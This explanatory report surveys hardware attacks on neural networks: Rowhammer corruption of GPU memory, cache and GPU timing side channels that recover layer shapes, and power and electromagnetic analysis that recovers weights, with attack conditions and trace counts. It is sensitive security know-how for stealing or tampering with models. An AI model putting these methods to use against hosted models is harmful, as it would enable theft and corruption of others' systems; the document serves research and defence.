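# Physical and remote hardware attacks on neural networks, and the threat to cloud-hosted models

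## Model weights, cloud servers and the attacker's level of access

Hardware attacks on neural networks use the machine that runs a model to steal or damage the model. A working processor takes a measurable time over each operation, draws a varying current, gives off electromagnetic waves and moves data over wires and through memory chips. An attacker who can observe or disturb any of this may learn how the model is built, copy part of it or corrupt it, without finding a flaw in the software that serves it. The risk to a company that sells access to a secret model depends mostly on which part of the model the attacker wants and how close to the machine the attacker can get.

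### Architecture and weights

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, does some arithmetic and passes a new list on. The simplest common layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of numbers $W$, written $y = Wx$. With three inputs and two outputs it might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1.6 \\ 1.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1.2 & 0.3 \\ 2.0 & 0.1 & -0.7 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

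The top output is 0.5 × 1 − 1.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = −1.6. The six entries of $W$ are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs become useful. A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. The architecture of this layer is a matrix multiplication with three inputs and two outputs.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs can be described in a short phrase, but it has 16.8 million weights, which take up about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. According to estimates collected by the research organisation RAND (2024), the weights of the largest models already took up terabytes. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough to leave a company "in the mind of an engineer", and many engineers need to know it.

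The weights are also expensive to produce. They are the end product of the computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements behind a model, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs. The thief still needs the computing power to run the model, which costs far less, and the architecture, which the thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that design know-how, by contrast, generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact, because it is spread across code, documents and people's knowledge. Weights can be stolen by copying a file.

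*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, distinguishes between stealing a model's exact properties, such as its weights, and stealing its behaviour. An attacker does not need the exact weights to make a functional copy, which is a model that gives the same answers as the original on the inputs that matter to the attacker.

### Where the weights lie in a server

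A cloud-hosted model is stored as a file on a disk or a storage server. When the service starts, the server's main processor reads the file into its own memory and sends the weights to the GPU's memory over PCIe, the link between processor and GPU. Most data-centre accelerators use HBM, stacks of memory inside the same package as the GPU. Workstation cards and some server cards use GDDR, separate memory chips on the circuit board. The weights stay in the GPU's memory, unchanged, while the service runs. For every query, the GPU's compute units fetch them, multiply them by the incoming numbers and write back the results.

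In *CloakLM*, which proposes a defence against weight theft, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) measured traffic on the PCIe link while a model was serving. Traffic peaked at 6 gigabytes per second while the weights were loading, on a link that can carry 32, and was low afterwards. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights, 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, crosses the link in about three seconds. An attacker tapping the link therefore has to capture the weights as they load or wait for a restart, whereas one who can read GPU memory has as long as the service runs to copy them.

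Encryption protects the weights along only part of this route. The model's owner can encrypt the file on disk, but the processor has to decrypt it before use. On an ordinary server, the weights are then unencrypted in the processor's memory, on the PCIe link and in GPU memory. Confidential computing, a set of processor and GPU modes that use hardware to block access by the machine's operator, encrypts the processor's memory and the PCIe traffic but not GPU memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that code and data must be in GPU memory in plaintext before the GPU can execute anything, and that the Nvidia H100 protects that memory only with access rules.

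Nvidia's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the GPU package and probes the wires to the HBM, because Nvidia considers this highly impractical. Jain and colleagues count it as a remaining exposure. They report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to latency and that most inference (running a trained model) is done without it, so the disagreement currently has little practical effect for most services.

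An attacker with a raw dump of GPU memory can rebuild a model without being told which bytes belong to which layer, because serving software tends to place weights in long unbroken runs, in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues rebuilt models of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, using only a raw dump, the architecture, and one known input with its correct output.

### Four levels of access

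Physical access means that the attacker can touch the machine and attach probes or devices to it. The 2021 Hermes attack needed this access because the attackers put a snooping device on the PCIe link and reconstructed networks, including their weights, from the packets they captured. In a cloud, the people with this access are the operator's technicians, maintenance contractors and anyone who handled the server before it was installed. The company that owns the model often lacks it, because a firm that rents accelerators controls its software but not the hardware. The buyer of a drone or a smart camera, by contrast, can open it at leisure. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), a study of weight recovery from power measurements, takes this kind of device as its setting.

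Proximity means that the attacker is within metres of the machine but does not touch it. A running chip emits electromagnetic radiation, and an antenna can pick up some of it. *Kraken* (2026) covers electromagnetic attacks on neural networks both in the near field, with a probe close to the chip, and in the far field, from a distance. Only the far-field attacks count as proximity. Anyone within metres of a server in a data centre is already inside the building, so the possible attackers are largely the people who could also get physical access, plus visitors and the staff of other customers with equipment in the same hall.

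A co-located attacker runs ordinary code on the same machine or chip as the victim and needs no physical access. Cloud operators make this possible whenever they divide one server among several customers, so in principle anyone who can rent part of a server can become a co-located attacker. In *GPUBreach* (2026), a program without special privileges that shares a GPU with its victim gains read and write access to all of the GPU's memory, provided the card's error correction is off. It is much less clear whether a customer can get a program placed next to a valuable model. Jain and colleagues note that large language models in production typically occupy whole servers because of their size. Smaller models on shared platforms are more exposed, and so is any server on which the attacker has compromised other software.

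A network-only attacker can only send queries to the model and observe the replies, as any customer can. In the extreme case of the small layer above, the input (1, 0, 0) returns the first column of $W$, and three such queries recover all six weights. Oliynyk and colleagues describe attacks that solve equations of this kind to extract simple models at one to four queries per weight. They add that ten queries per weight might be feasible for a model with 1,000 weights but prohibitive for one with millions. None of this uses the hardware, and about the only thing a network-only attacker can observe about the machine is how long each reply takes.

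An attack is remote if a co-located or network-only attacker can carry it out, so one that requires an antenna in the next room is not remote.

The operator's staff do not fit these levels well. A technician has physical access. An administrator who works remotely never touches the server but controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, and can copy a customer's memory if the server lacks confidential computing. This administrator has far more power than a co-located attacker and does not need a hardware attack to use it. Gu and colleagues list malicious cloud administrators, with physical or remote access, among the adversaries that confidential computing has to withstand.

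### Inferring, reading and changing data

A side channel is an unintended signal from a computation, such as its timing or power draw, from which an attacker can infer a secret. Qaiss and colleagues also list electromagnetic, optical and acoustic signals. The attacker records the signal in what are called traces, then uses statistics to find the secret that best explains them. The result is always an estimate, and a weak signal can require a large number of traces.

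The Hermes attackers read the weights directly from the link, so they did not have to estimate them. For that reason, Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSteal*, called the method "essentially an *overt channel*" that encrypting the traffic would stop. Encryption helps much less against side channels, because a compute unit has to multiply the decrypted numbers and its power draw varies with them.

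An attacker can also change data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that one user of a time-shared GPU can corrupt another user's model and lower its accuracy. Such tampering steals nothing by itself, but it can make theft possible. The attack in *GPUBreach* alters the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program may use, so that a program can then read any of the GPU's memory.

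GPUHammer and GPUBreach both rely on Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. DRAM, which includes GDDR and HBM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Opening a row to read it makes the charge in adjacent rows leak slightly faster. A program that opens the same rows repeatedly can drain a neighbouring cell before the chip's regular refresh restores it, turning a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The program never writes to the row it damages, so write permissions do not prevent the attack. Researchers found the effect in CPU memory more than a decade ago but first demonstrated it on GPUs in 2025.

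The standard protection is an error-correcting code, or ECC. The memory stores a few extra check bits with each block of data and recomputes them when it reads the block. If a single bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches identifies it and the memory repairs it. If two have flipped, the usual code detects the error but cannot repair it. Three flips can produce the same pattern as one flip somewhere else, in which case the memory changes that other bit and the data stays wrong. Nvidia recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. It had been giving that advice for a year, according to *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026), when *GPUThor* (2026) presented an attack that defeats ECC on workstation GPUs. GPUBreach reports that on cards with GDDR memory, ECC takes away up to 10 per cent of speed and 6 per cent of memory capacity, which gives some owners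 a reason to leave it off.

### The claim that hardware attacks stop at the architecture

A common summary of this field is that hardware attacks either recover only the architecture or need physical access. If that is right, no remote hardware attack recovers the weights of a model worth stealing, and a company that trusts its data centre has little reason to worry about losing its weights this way.

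In *DeepSteal*, Rakin and colleagues wrote in 2021 of earlier side-channel attacks that "to date, no attacks can steal information about model weights", having set Hermes aside as an overt channel. Taken literally, this was wrong, because CSI-NN had recovered the weights of small networks from a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions in 2019. The claim is much closer to the truth for attacks by programs running on the same machine as the model. *DeepSteal* itself became an exception, since it leaked part of a model's weight bits to such a program and used training to fill in the rest.

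The pattern still mostly held in 2023. That year, *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues) tabulated eight representative attacks, including its own. Five needed proximity or physical access. The other three were Cache Telepathy and DeepTheft, which recovered architectures, and DeepSteal, which recovered some weight bits. In a survey the same year, Oliynyk and colleagues stated that an attacker with only software access to a device, who therefore depends on cache and timing signals, can extract nothing beyond the architecture. DeepSteal is an exception, since its attacker is an unprivileged program, but the survey classifies it under hardware access.

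Physical access does not guarantee a successful attack. According to Qaiss and colleagues, earlier side-channel work recovered only small numbers of weights, either from the shallow layers of small models or by assuming that the attacker already knew the preceding weights. They still regarded full recovery of exact weights under realistic conditions as an open problem in November 2026.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who co-led the DeepSteal paper, returned to the question on 6 April 2026 in a post on the SIGARCH blog Computer Architecture Today. He wrote that, now that models have billions of weights, "none of the existing side channels can scalably and predictably recover model parameter information". This claim is much weaker than the 2021 statement, since Rakin accepts that some weights leak and denies only that the leak scales. He doubts that complete recovery is a sensible goal for a large model.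 He expects more from attackers who collect coarse facts, such as how many weights are zero or what number format the weights use, and then use those facts to train a functional copy.

Rakin's sentence is also only about side channels. A program that flips bits until it can read GPU memory, as in GPUBreach, reads the weights directly instead of inferring them from a signal. He could therefore be right about side channels even if the broader claim about all hardware attacks is false.

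## Why caches and timing reveal layer shapes but not weights

A program running on the same chip as a model competes with it for caches, compute units and links, even though the operating system and hardware stop it from reading the model's memory. When the model's work slows the program down, the program can time the delay and infer what the model was doing. Since 2018, such attacks have recovered the number and size of a network's layers. They have not recovered the weights, and better measurements would probably not help much, because ordinary matrix code takes the same steps whatever the weights are.

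### Timing a shared cache

A cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that keeps copies of recently used data and instructions. Reading data from the cache is much faster than reading it from main memory, and any program can time its own reads. The cores of a processor usually share their largest cache, so one program's activity affects how fast another program can read data.

Attackers exploit this with two main techniques. In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills part of the cache with data, waits, and reads the same data again. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share a copy of a software library in memory. The attacker removes a piece of the library's code from the cache, waits, and reads it back. A fast read means the victim ran that code during the wait.

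*Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an early cache attack that recovered the number and types of a network's layers. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) also recovered the sizes of the layers. Its attacker is co-located with the model and knows which mathematical library the model uses.

### Counting blocks

A large matrix does not fit in the cache, so libraries multiply matrices in blocks. If the code handles 256 rows at a time, a matrix with $m$ rows takes $\lceil m/256 \rceil$ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, a matrix with 1,600 rows takes 7 rounds. Block sizes are public in open-source libraries, so an attacker who counts 7 rounds knows that the matrix has between 1,537 and 1,792 rows.

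The length of the last rounds narrows this range to a single value. OpenBLAS, an open-source library that Yan and colleagues attacked, avoids a tiny final block by dividing the remaining rows evenly between the last two rounds. With 1,600 rows, five rounds handle 256 rows each and the last two handle 160 each. A round of 160 rows takes about 0.625 times as long as a full one, so the attacker can calculate

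$$m = (7-2) \times 256 + 2 \times 0.625 \times 256 = 1600.$$

A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, and the library runs three nested loops of this kind. The attacker counts the rounds by watching the cache for the library's routines that copy blocks into a buffer and multiply them. In one trace that Yan and colleagues recorded, the library ran one copying routine three times and another 11 times. The attacker puts such counts into formulas like the one above. The method gives only a range when a dimension is smaller than two blocks, because there is no full round to compare.

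An attacker can work out most of the architecture from the matrix sizes. A fully connected layer takes one multiplication, so the number of multiplications gives the number of layers, and the number of rows in each weight matrix gives the layer's width. A shortcut, where the network adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, shows up as an unusually long pause between two multiplications. Simple arithmetic rules out many of the remaining options. For one layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, the trace narrowed a dimension to between 524 and 1,536, and only the true value, 784, was consistent with whole-number filter and pooling sizes.

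None of this involves the weights. Take the 2-by-3 matrix from the previous section and replace all six numbers with others. The library still copies the same blocks and calls the same routines in the same order, and each multiplication takes as long as before. Two layers of equal shape and different weights therefore give the same trace, apart from noise. If $T$ is the trace and $\varepsilon$ the noise, then

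$$T = g(m, k, n) + \varepsilon,$$

where $m$, $k$ and $n$ are the matrix dimensions. $W$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so averaging a thousand traces removes $\varepsilon$ and gives a very accurate picture of the shape.

### How much Cache Telepathy recovered

The test machine was a desktop workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3, and the attacker and victim ran under the same operating system. In the 2020 USENIX Security version of the paper, Yan and colleagues measured success by how many candidate architectures the attacker still had to consider. They allowed each convolutional layer (the standard layer in image networks) 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter sizes, or 352 settings. The image classifier VGG-16 has five distinct layers, and the attack reduced its $352^5$ candidates, or about 5.4 × 10¹², to 16. For ResNet-50, whose shortcuts add many possible connections,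 it reduced more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ candidates to 512.

Those OpenBLAS results are the best ones. Intel's MKL library uses different code for small matrices, and there Flush+Reload left 64 candidates for VGG-16 and 6,144 for ResNet-50, while Prime+Probe left 1,936 for VGG-16 and 5.7 × 10¹⁵ for ResNet-50. Yan and colleagues point out that most cloud providers have turned off the memory sharing that Flush+Reload relies on, so Prime+Probe is the more realistic technique in a cloud. An attacker using it there against a ResNet-50 running on MKL would have learned a lot about three of the network's four modules but still been far from the full design.

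### The same leak on GPUs

Yan and colleagues attacked a CPU because much commercial inference still ran on CPUs. Large models now run on GPUs, where an attacker can time other shared components.

When several programs share a GPU, it normally runs them in turns, switching from one program's context to the next. *Leaky DNN* (Wei and colleagues, 2020) used this context switching to steal details of a neural network. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) groups it with attacks in which a spy program shares the GPU with its victim and reads performance counters. The hardware uses these counters to tally events, such as bytes moved, so that developers can tune their code. According to *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), a 2019 driver patch lets Nvidia's customers block ordinary users from reading the counters.

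*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, a 2026 conference paper by Kim, Lim and colleagues, describes an attack that does not use the counters. The spy program runs an empty loop that lasts slightly longer than one turn. The GPU interrupts the loop, runs the victim for a turn and then returns to the loop. Subtracting the loop's known length from the elapsed time leaves the length of the victim's turn. A classifier matches a long series of these measurements against series that the attacker recorded earlier from 20 published image networks.

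Kim and colleagues' results also support the claim that traces depend on a network's layer shapes rather than its weights. They attacked networks during training, when the weights change after every batch of images, and the pattern for a given design still recurred from batch to batch. When the victim trained on images that the attacker had never profiled, the average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, fell only from 94.8 to 94.0 per cent. Other programs running on the GPU lowered the score much more. It was about 86 per cent when the same number of background programs ran during profiling and attack, and 50 per cent in the worst case when the numbers differed. Random guessing among 20 designs would be right 5 per cent of the time.

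Servers for large models contain several GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, and an attacker on one GPU can use this link to attack another. Dutta and colleagues found that each GPU caches data from its own memory, even when another GPU requests it. A program on one GPU can therefore reserve memory on a second GPU, fill part of that GPU's cache and run Prime+Probe from the first. In their test, a small network with 64 neurons in its hidden layer caused 5,653 cache misses on average, and one with 512 neurons caused 10,197. The miss counts distinguished the four sizes they tried on an otherwise quiet machine, but measuring an unknown layer would be much harder.

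Zhang and colleagues timed the link itself, as the short paper *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) had done earlier. The spy repeatedly sends small packets over NVLink and records how long each takes, because other traffic delays them. Where the counters are open, the spy can also read how many bytes everyone on the link has moved. These measurements distinguished 18 applications, 10 of them neural networks, but Zhang and colleagues left the sizes of individual layers to future work. They also found that the counters leaked information between two virtual machines on a Google Cloud server. The attacker reopens the counters by installing an old driver in its own virtual machine, and the victim does not need to change anything. They tested this leak by identifying which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was rendering, with an F1 score of 88.57 per cent, but did not try it on a neural network.

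In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues used the image decoder in Nvidia's server GPUs as a side channel. During training, the decoder unpacks a batch of images, then waits while the network processes them. A deeper network takes longer, so the decoder is idle more of the time. An ordinary user can read the decoder's load through Nvidia's monitoring interface without running anything on the GPU.

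| Work | Machine | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Intel Xeon E3 workstation | Ordinary process on the same chip; knowledge of the library | Layer sizes and connections | 16 candidates left for VGG-16, 512 for ResNet-50 |
| Kim and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090 | Ordinary program on the same GPU | Which of 20 known networks is training | F1 of 94.4% on average |
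| Dutta and colleagues | DGX-1 server with eight P100 GPUs | Ordinary account, program on another GPU | Which of six programs is running; hidden-layer size among four | 99.91% for the programs; clear separation for layer size, no accuracy figure |
| Miao and colleagues | A100 | Ordinary account and the monitoring interface | Which of four known networks is training | Separation visible in a plot, no accuracy figure |
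| Zhang and colleagues | DGX-1 with P100s; Google Cloud with V100s | Ordinary account; open counters help | Which of 18 applications is running | F1 up to 97.78% on two GPUs with counters, 73.41% on eight cloud GPUs with timing alone |

All the GPU attacks in the table pick an answer from a list the attacker prepared in advance. They are more limited in this respect than the older CPU attack, which could measure a layer the attacker had never seen. High success rates on short lists are weak evidence that the GPU attacks would work on an unpublished model with an unfamiliar design.

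Nvidia's strongest barrier between customers on one GPU is Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG, which gives each customer separate compute units, cache and memory. Dutta and colleagues recommend this kind of partitioning, although the DGX-1 lacks it. But Miao and colleagues found that MIG partitions on an A100 still share the PCIe link to the processor, so copying data in one partition slows copying in another. *MIGraine*, a 2026 attack cited in *PAGE404* (2026), gets its signal from partitions competing over page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program tries to access memory that is not in place.

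### What an architecture is worth to an attacker

An attacker who wants a functional copy of a hosted model can send it many inputs, record the answers and train their own network on the pairs. The attacker must first choose an architecture, and every wrong choice wastes a full training run. Without a side channel to narrow the options, the search would be impractical. Yan and colleagues estimated the cost of testing the candidates that remained after their side-channel attack, assuming two days on one GPU per run at $3 an hour. Testing all 16 for VGG-16 would cost about $2,000, and all 512 for ResNet-50 about $74,000. Testing the 6,144 candidates that Flush+Reload left on MKL would cost more than $884,000.

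These prices are for image classifiers. If a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars, an attacker can't afford to train even 16 candidates and would have to tell them apart with small-scale experiments or by other means. A leaked architecture is still useful at that scale because it shows a competitor which design choices a leading laboratory made, but it saves very little of the cost of training.

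Knowing the architecture also makes a model easier to fool. Attackers do this with adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Attackers without the weights usually build these inputs against a substitute model and hope they also work on the original. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019) obtained the architecture from memory addresses and PCIe events. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer then succeeded 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 to 25.5 per cent without the architecture. Yan and colleagues say that attacks that test whether a given record was in the training data also need a network with the right architecture.

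Recovering a model's layer shapes is less useful to an attacker when the design is public. Rakin observed on Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications use some version of an existing model, such as GPT or Llama, so recovering the architecture often means identifying which one it is. Kim and colleagues did this for 20 image networks. An attacker who identifies a model as ResNet-50 learns a design that anyone can download. This can still be a useful hint, because the published weights may be close to the victim's if the victim only fine-tuned them for a new task. If a laboratory keeps both its design and its weights secret, an attacker would have to measure the layers one by one, which the GPU attacks have not yet done.

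### Why the weights do not show up in the trace

These channels are fast enough to carry billions of weights. Dutta and colleagues also built a covert channel, in which a program on one GPU deliberately sends data to a spy on another by touching or not touching parts of the shared cache. It carried 3.95 megabytes per second with an error rate of 1.3 per cent. At that speed, the 16-gigabyte model from the previous section would take a little over an hour, plus some extra time for correcting errors. But the sender chooses its memory accesses according to the data, while a model server reads all of its weights in a fixed order for every query, so the pattern of its reads is the same for any set of weights.

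Identifying one design among 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities takes about 155 bits of information. The attack on ResNet-50 left 512 candidates, so it supplied all but nine of those bits. The 4,096-by-4,096 layer from the previous section holds 268 million bits of weights, more than a million times as many as it takes to identify the design.

However, a trace does not depend only on layer shapes, because values can affect timing a little, even in ordinary networks. In 2020, *Telekine* reported an attack that correctly classified ImageNet images just by timing the programs that a GPU ran on them. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* used Flush+Reload traces on a CPU to infer the label of an unknown input. Both attacks sort inputs into categories after learning what each category's traces look like. Recovering weights this way would be much harder, because the attacker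 would need a measurable effect for each of millions of numbers, and those effects are all mixed together in one timing.

### Code that does depend on the data

The argument above no longer holds for some programs that take shortcuts depending on the numbers. For example, code that skips multiplications by zero finishes sooner when a layer has many zero weights, so its running time reveals roughly how many there are. Skipping zeros in the data that passes between layers can reveal more. Suppose a neuron has one input $x$, a weight $w$ and a constant $b$, and its output is $\max(0,\, wx + b)$. The output changes between zero and a positive number at $x = -b/w$. An attacker who can choose $x$ and see where the skipping starts or stops learns the ratio $b/w$, although not $b$ or $w$ separately. In a large layer, thousands of neurons skip at the same time and the attacker sees only the total,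 so this works much better in theory than it would on a busy server. THOR, a timing attack on the matrix unit of recent Intel processors, shows that zero weights can be detectable in practice, at least on a CPU.

Early exit is another shortcut, in which a network stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence in the answer is high enough, so easy inputs take less time than hard ones. The stopping point depends on the input and the weights, but it is only one small number per query.

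The GPU attacks of 2025 and 2026 that use such shortcuts rely on expert routing. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The selection depends on the text, so a record of which experts ran contains information about the text. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) tests how much of a prompt such a record reveals, but deliberately leaves out how an attacker would extract the record from a side channel.

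*MoEcho* (2025) covers that step on an Nvidia A6000. The attacker reads performance counters to see how much work each expert received, and watches the GPU's address-translation cache to find the order in which the experts ran. Each expert's weights lie in a different place in memory, so running an expert brings its addresses into that cache. The attack, which aimed to learn users' prompts, recovered most of the expert sequence in DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a model with 64 experts per layer. A comparable attack on Intel's matrix unit, *GATEBLEED* (2025), distinguished a larger expert from a smaller one without error.

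*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) targeted a hidden instruction instead. Many AI agents have a setting in their prompt that determines whether they ask for permission before a risky action. The attacker runs a program on the same A100 as the agent and times only that program. The model reads the instruction before the measurement begins, and the task that follows is worded identically under both settings. The instruction still affects which experts run for each later token, and this changes the timing if the runtime starts each chosen expert as a separate job. Fu and colleagues identified the setting with 94.17 per cent balanced accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.82 per cent on tasks where the agent would act the same way under either setting.

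The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the exact task and the two possible settings, and had a copy of the model on which to record both settings in advance. No third program was using the same part of the GPU. The attack therefore starts from the weights and recovers one bit about how someone else has configured them. It was also easy to notice, since the probing raised the victim's median response time from about 2.5 seconds to 7.5.

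Routing could in principle leak something about the weights too, because the router's choice depends on its own weights. The leak would be small, since choosing one expert out of 64 reveals at most six bits per token and layer, and much of that reflects the text being processed. Serving software can also remove most of the signal. Some runtimes already combine the chosen experts into a fixed sequence of GPU operations, which no longer varies in the same way with the choice. Fu and colleagues found that padding the work to a constant number of slots defeated the classifiers they tried, but it required extra computation.

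## Recovering weights from power and electromagnetic measurements

The electricity a processor uses depends on a model's weights, even though the processor takes the same steps whatever the weights are. Transistors draw extra current when they switch, and how many switch depends on the numbers passing through the chip. An attacker with a probe on the machine can use this to test guesses about the weights, one weight at a time. Researchers have recovered weights this way from microcontrollers and, more recently, from small GPUs, but according to Qaiss and colleagues, nobody has yet recovered a whole realistic network.

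### Testing guesses against the power draw

Most of these attacks use correlation power analysis, a technique that cryptographers developed to extract secret keys. It works on neural networks because a processor can't compute a neuron's output in one go. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by its weight $w_i$ and adds the product to a running total, the partial sum:

$$z_{i+1} = w_i \cdot x_i + z_i, \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

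An attacker who knows the inputs and has already found the earlier weights knows everything in this step except $w_i$. The attacker can therefore calculate the partial sum that each possible value of $w_i$ would produce.

The attacker then turns each partial sum into a predicted power draw. One common prediction is the number of 1s in the binary form of the new sum, or its Hamming weight (the name has nothing to do with a model's weights). Another is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one on the chip. The attacker runs the model on many inputs, records a trace each time, and looks for the candidate whose predictions rise and fall with the measured power. If $h_t(c)$ is the prediction for candidate $c$ in trace $t$, and $p_t$ is the power measured at the moment of the addition, the match is the correlation

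$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sum_t \big(h_t(c)-\bar h(c)\big)\big(p_t-\bar p\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(h_t(c)-\bar h(c)\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(p_t-\bar p\big)^2}},$$

where the bars stand for averages over all traces. The correlation is 1 if predictions and measurements move exactly together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose the first weight of a neuron is 3 and the attacker is choosing between 3, 5, 6 and 7. The table gives invented power readings for five inputs, with the predicted number of 1s in the binary product for each candidate weight. For example, multiplying an input of 5 by the candidate 3 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary, so the prediction is four.

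| Input | Measured power | Bits set if $w=3$ | if $w=5$ | if $w=6$ | if $w=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 18.2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 15.7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 14.2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.98** | **−0.32** | **0.98** | **−0.30** |

Five traces are enough to rule out 5 and 7, but not to distinguish 3 from 6. Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits one place to the left, so multiplying any input by 3 or by 6 gives products with the same number of set bits. The next addition separates the two candidates. If the first input was 1 and the next product is also 1, the partial sum is 4 (binary 100, one bit set) for a weight of 3 and 7 (binary 111, three bits set) for a weight of 6.

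Such ties also occur with the floating-point numbers that most networks use, because halving such a number changes only its exponent. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) attacked a weight of 1.43 on a microcontroller. Their first pass left six candidates: the right value, its negative, and a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it. They then used finer predictions to identify the exact 32-bit number. In repeated trials with randomly selected traces, 171 traces were enough in 99 per cent of the trials and 263 in all of them.

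The conditions were close to ideal for the attack. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz and did its floating-point multiplications in software, which spread each one over many clock cycles. Fillo and colleagues had also recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with known weights, to learn how each bit count appears in the power signal. They recovered one weight, the first of the network's 67.

### From microcontrollers to edge GPUs

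The 2019 attack CSI-NN started this line of work. According to *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024), it recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons, the types of activation function and seven bits of each 32-bit weight from a small fully connected network. The network ran on a microcontroller, which suits this kind of attack because it does one multiplication at a time, so each weight's multiplication appears at a separate point in the trace.

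A GPU runs hundreds of threads at once, and the order in which it runs them can change from one recording to the next. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, showed that weights leak despite this from two Nvidia Jetson modules, small computers for products such as smart cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink, cooled the module with a fan and placed a tiny electromagnetic probe against the circuit board, between capacitors near the chip. They recorded the signal with an oscilloscope at ten billion samples a second and found no usable signal below five billion samples a second.

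They also needed to know when the chip handles each weight. They disassembled Nvidia's inference software to find the order of the partial sums. Then, on a device they controlled, they compared traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied. The two sets differ when the chip is using that weight. The attacker therefore needs a second device of the same type, in addition to knowing the network's architecture.

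Horvath and colleagues report recovering 9,564 weights and biases (the constants that neurons add to their sums) from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier, running on a Jetson Nano, which has 128 cores. The values were 16-bit floating-point numbers, and some needed up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, and lining them up in time took another day or two. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, which has 1,024 cores, the weights were 8-bit and needed about 300,000 traces on average and three million at most, but the team recovered only 316 of them, all from the first layer.

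The attack on the Orin Nano stopped at the first layer because of the way the chip multiplies 8-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the running total, so an attacker has to guess the four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. If the attacker can set three of the four inputs to zero, only one weight affects the sum and there are 256 candidates. This is easy in the first layer, where the attacker supplies the inputs. Deeper in the network, the inputs are the results of earlier layers, and the attacker would have to search for images that happen to produce zeros in the right places.

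Horvath and colleagues thought that a well-funded company or state could extract a full model. At their speed of about six minutes per 16-bit weight, a million weights would take one GPU more than 11 years, although many GPUs could share the work. Qaiss and colleagues later found that deeper layers need more traces than the first ones. Horvath and colleagues' estimate had assumed otherwise, because their attack makes no assumptions about what a layer's inputs look like.

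### Tensor Cores

BarraCUDA targeted the older general-purpose cores, but large models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, units in recent Nvidia GPUs that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Chmielewski and three others extended the attack to Tensor Cores on the Jetson Orin Nano, running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. They photographed the chip's internal layout using infrared light, which passes through silicon, and placed the probe directly over a block containing a Tensor Core.

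BarraCUDA had predicted the power draw of a single thread and treated everything else as noise. But a GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and on a Tensor Core one group multiplies the same weights by 16 different inputs at once. Horvath's team added up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results, which matches the chip's actual power draw much more closely. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network.

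The size of the improvement is unclear. *Kraken* gives its average as 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and compares this with millions for BarraCUDA. But BarraCUDA also averaged about 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights on the same module. The newer attack therefore needed between a third as many traces and the same number, though it targeted a faster chip and a harder type of core.

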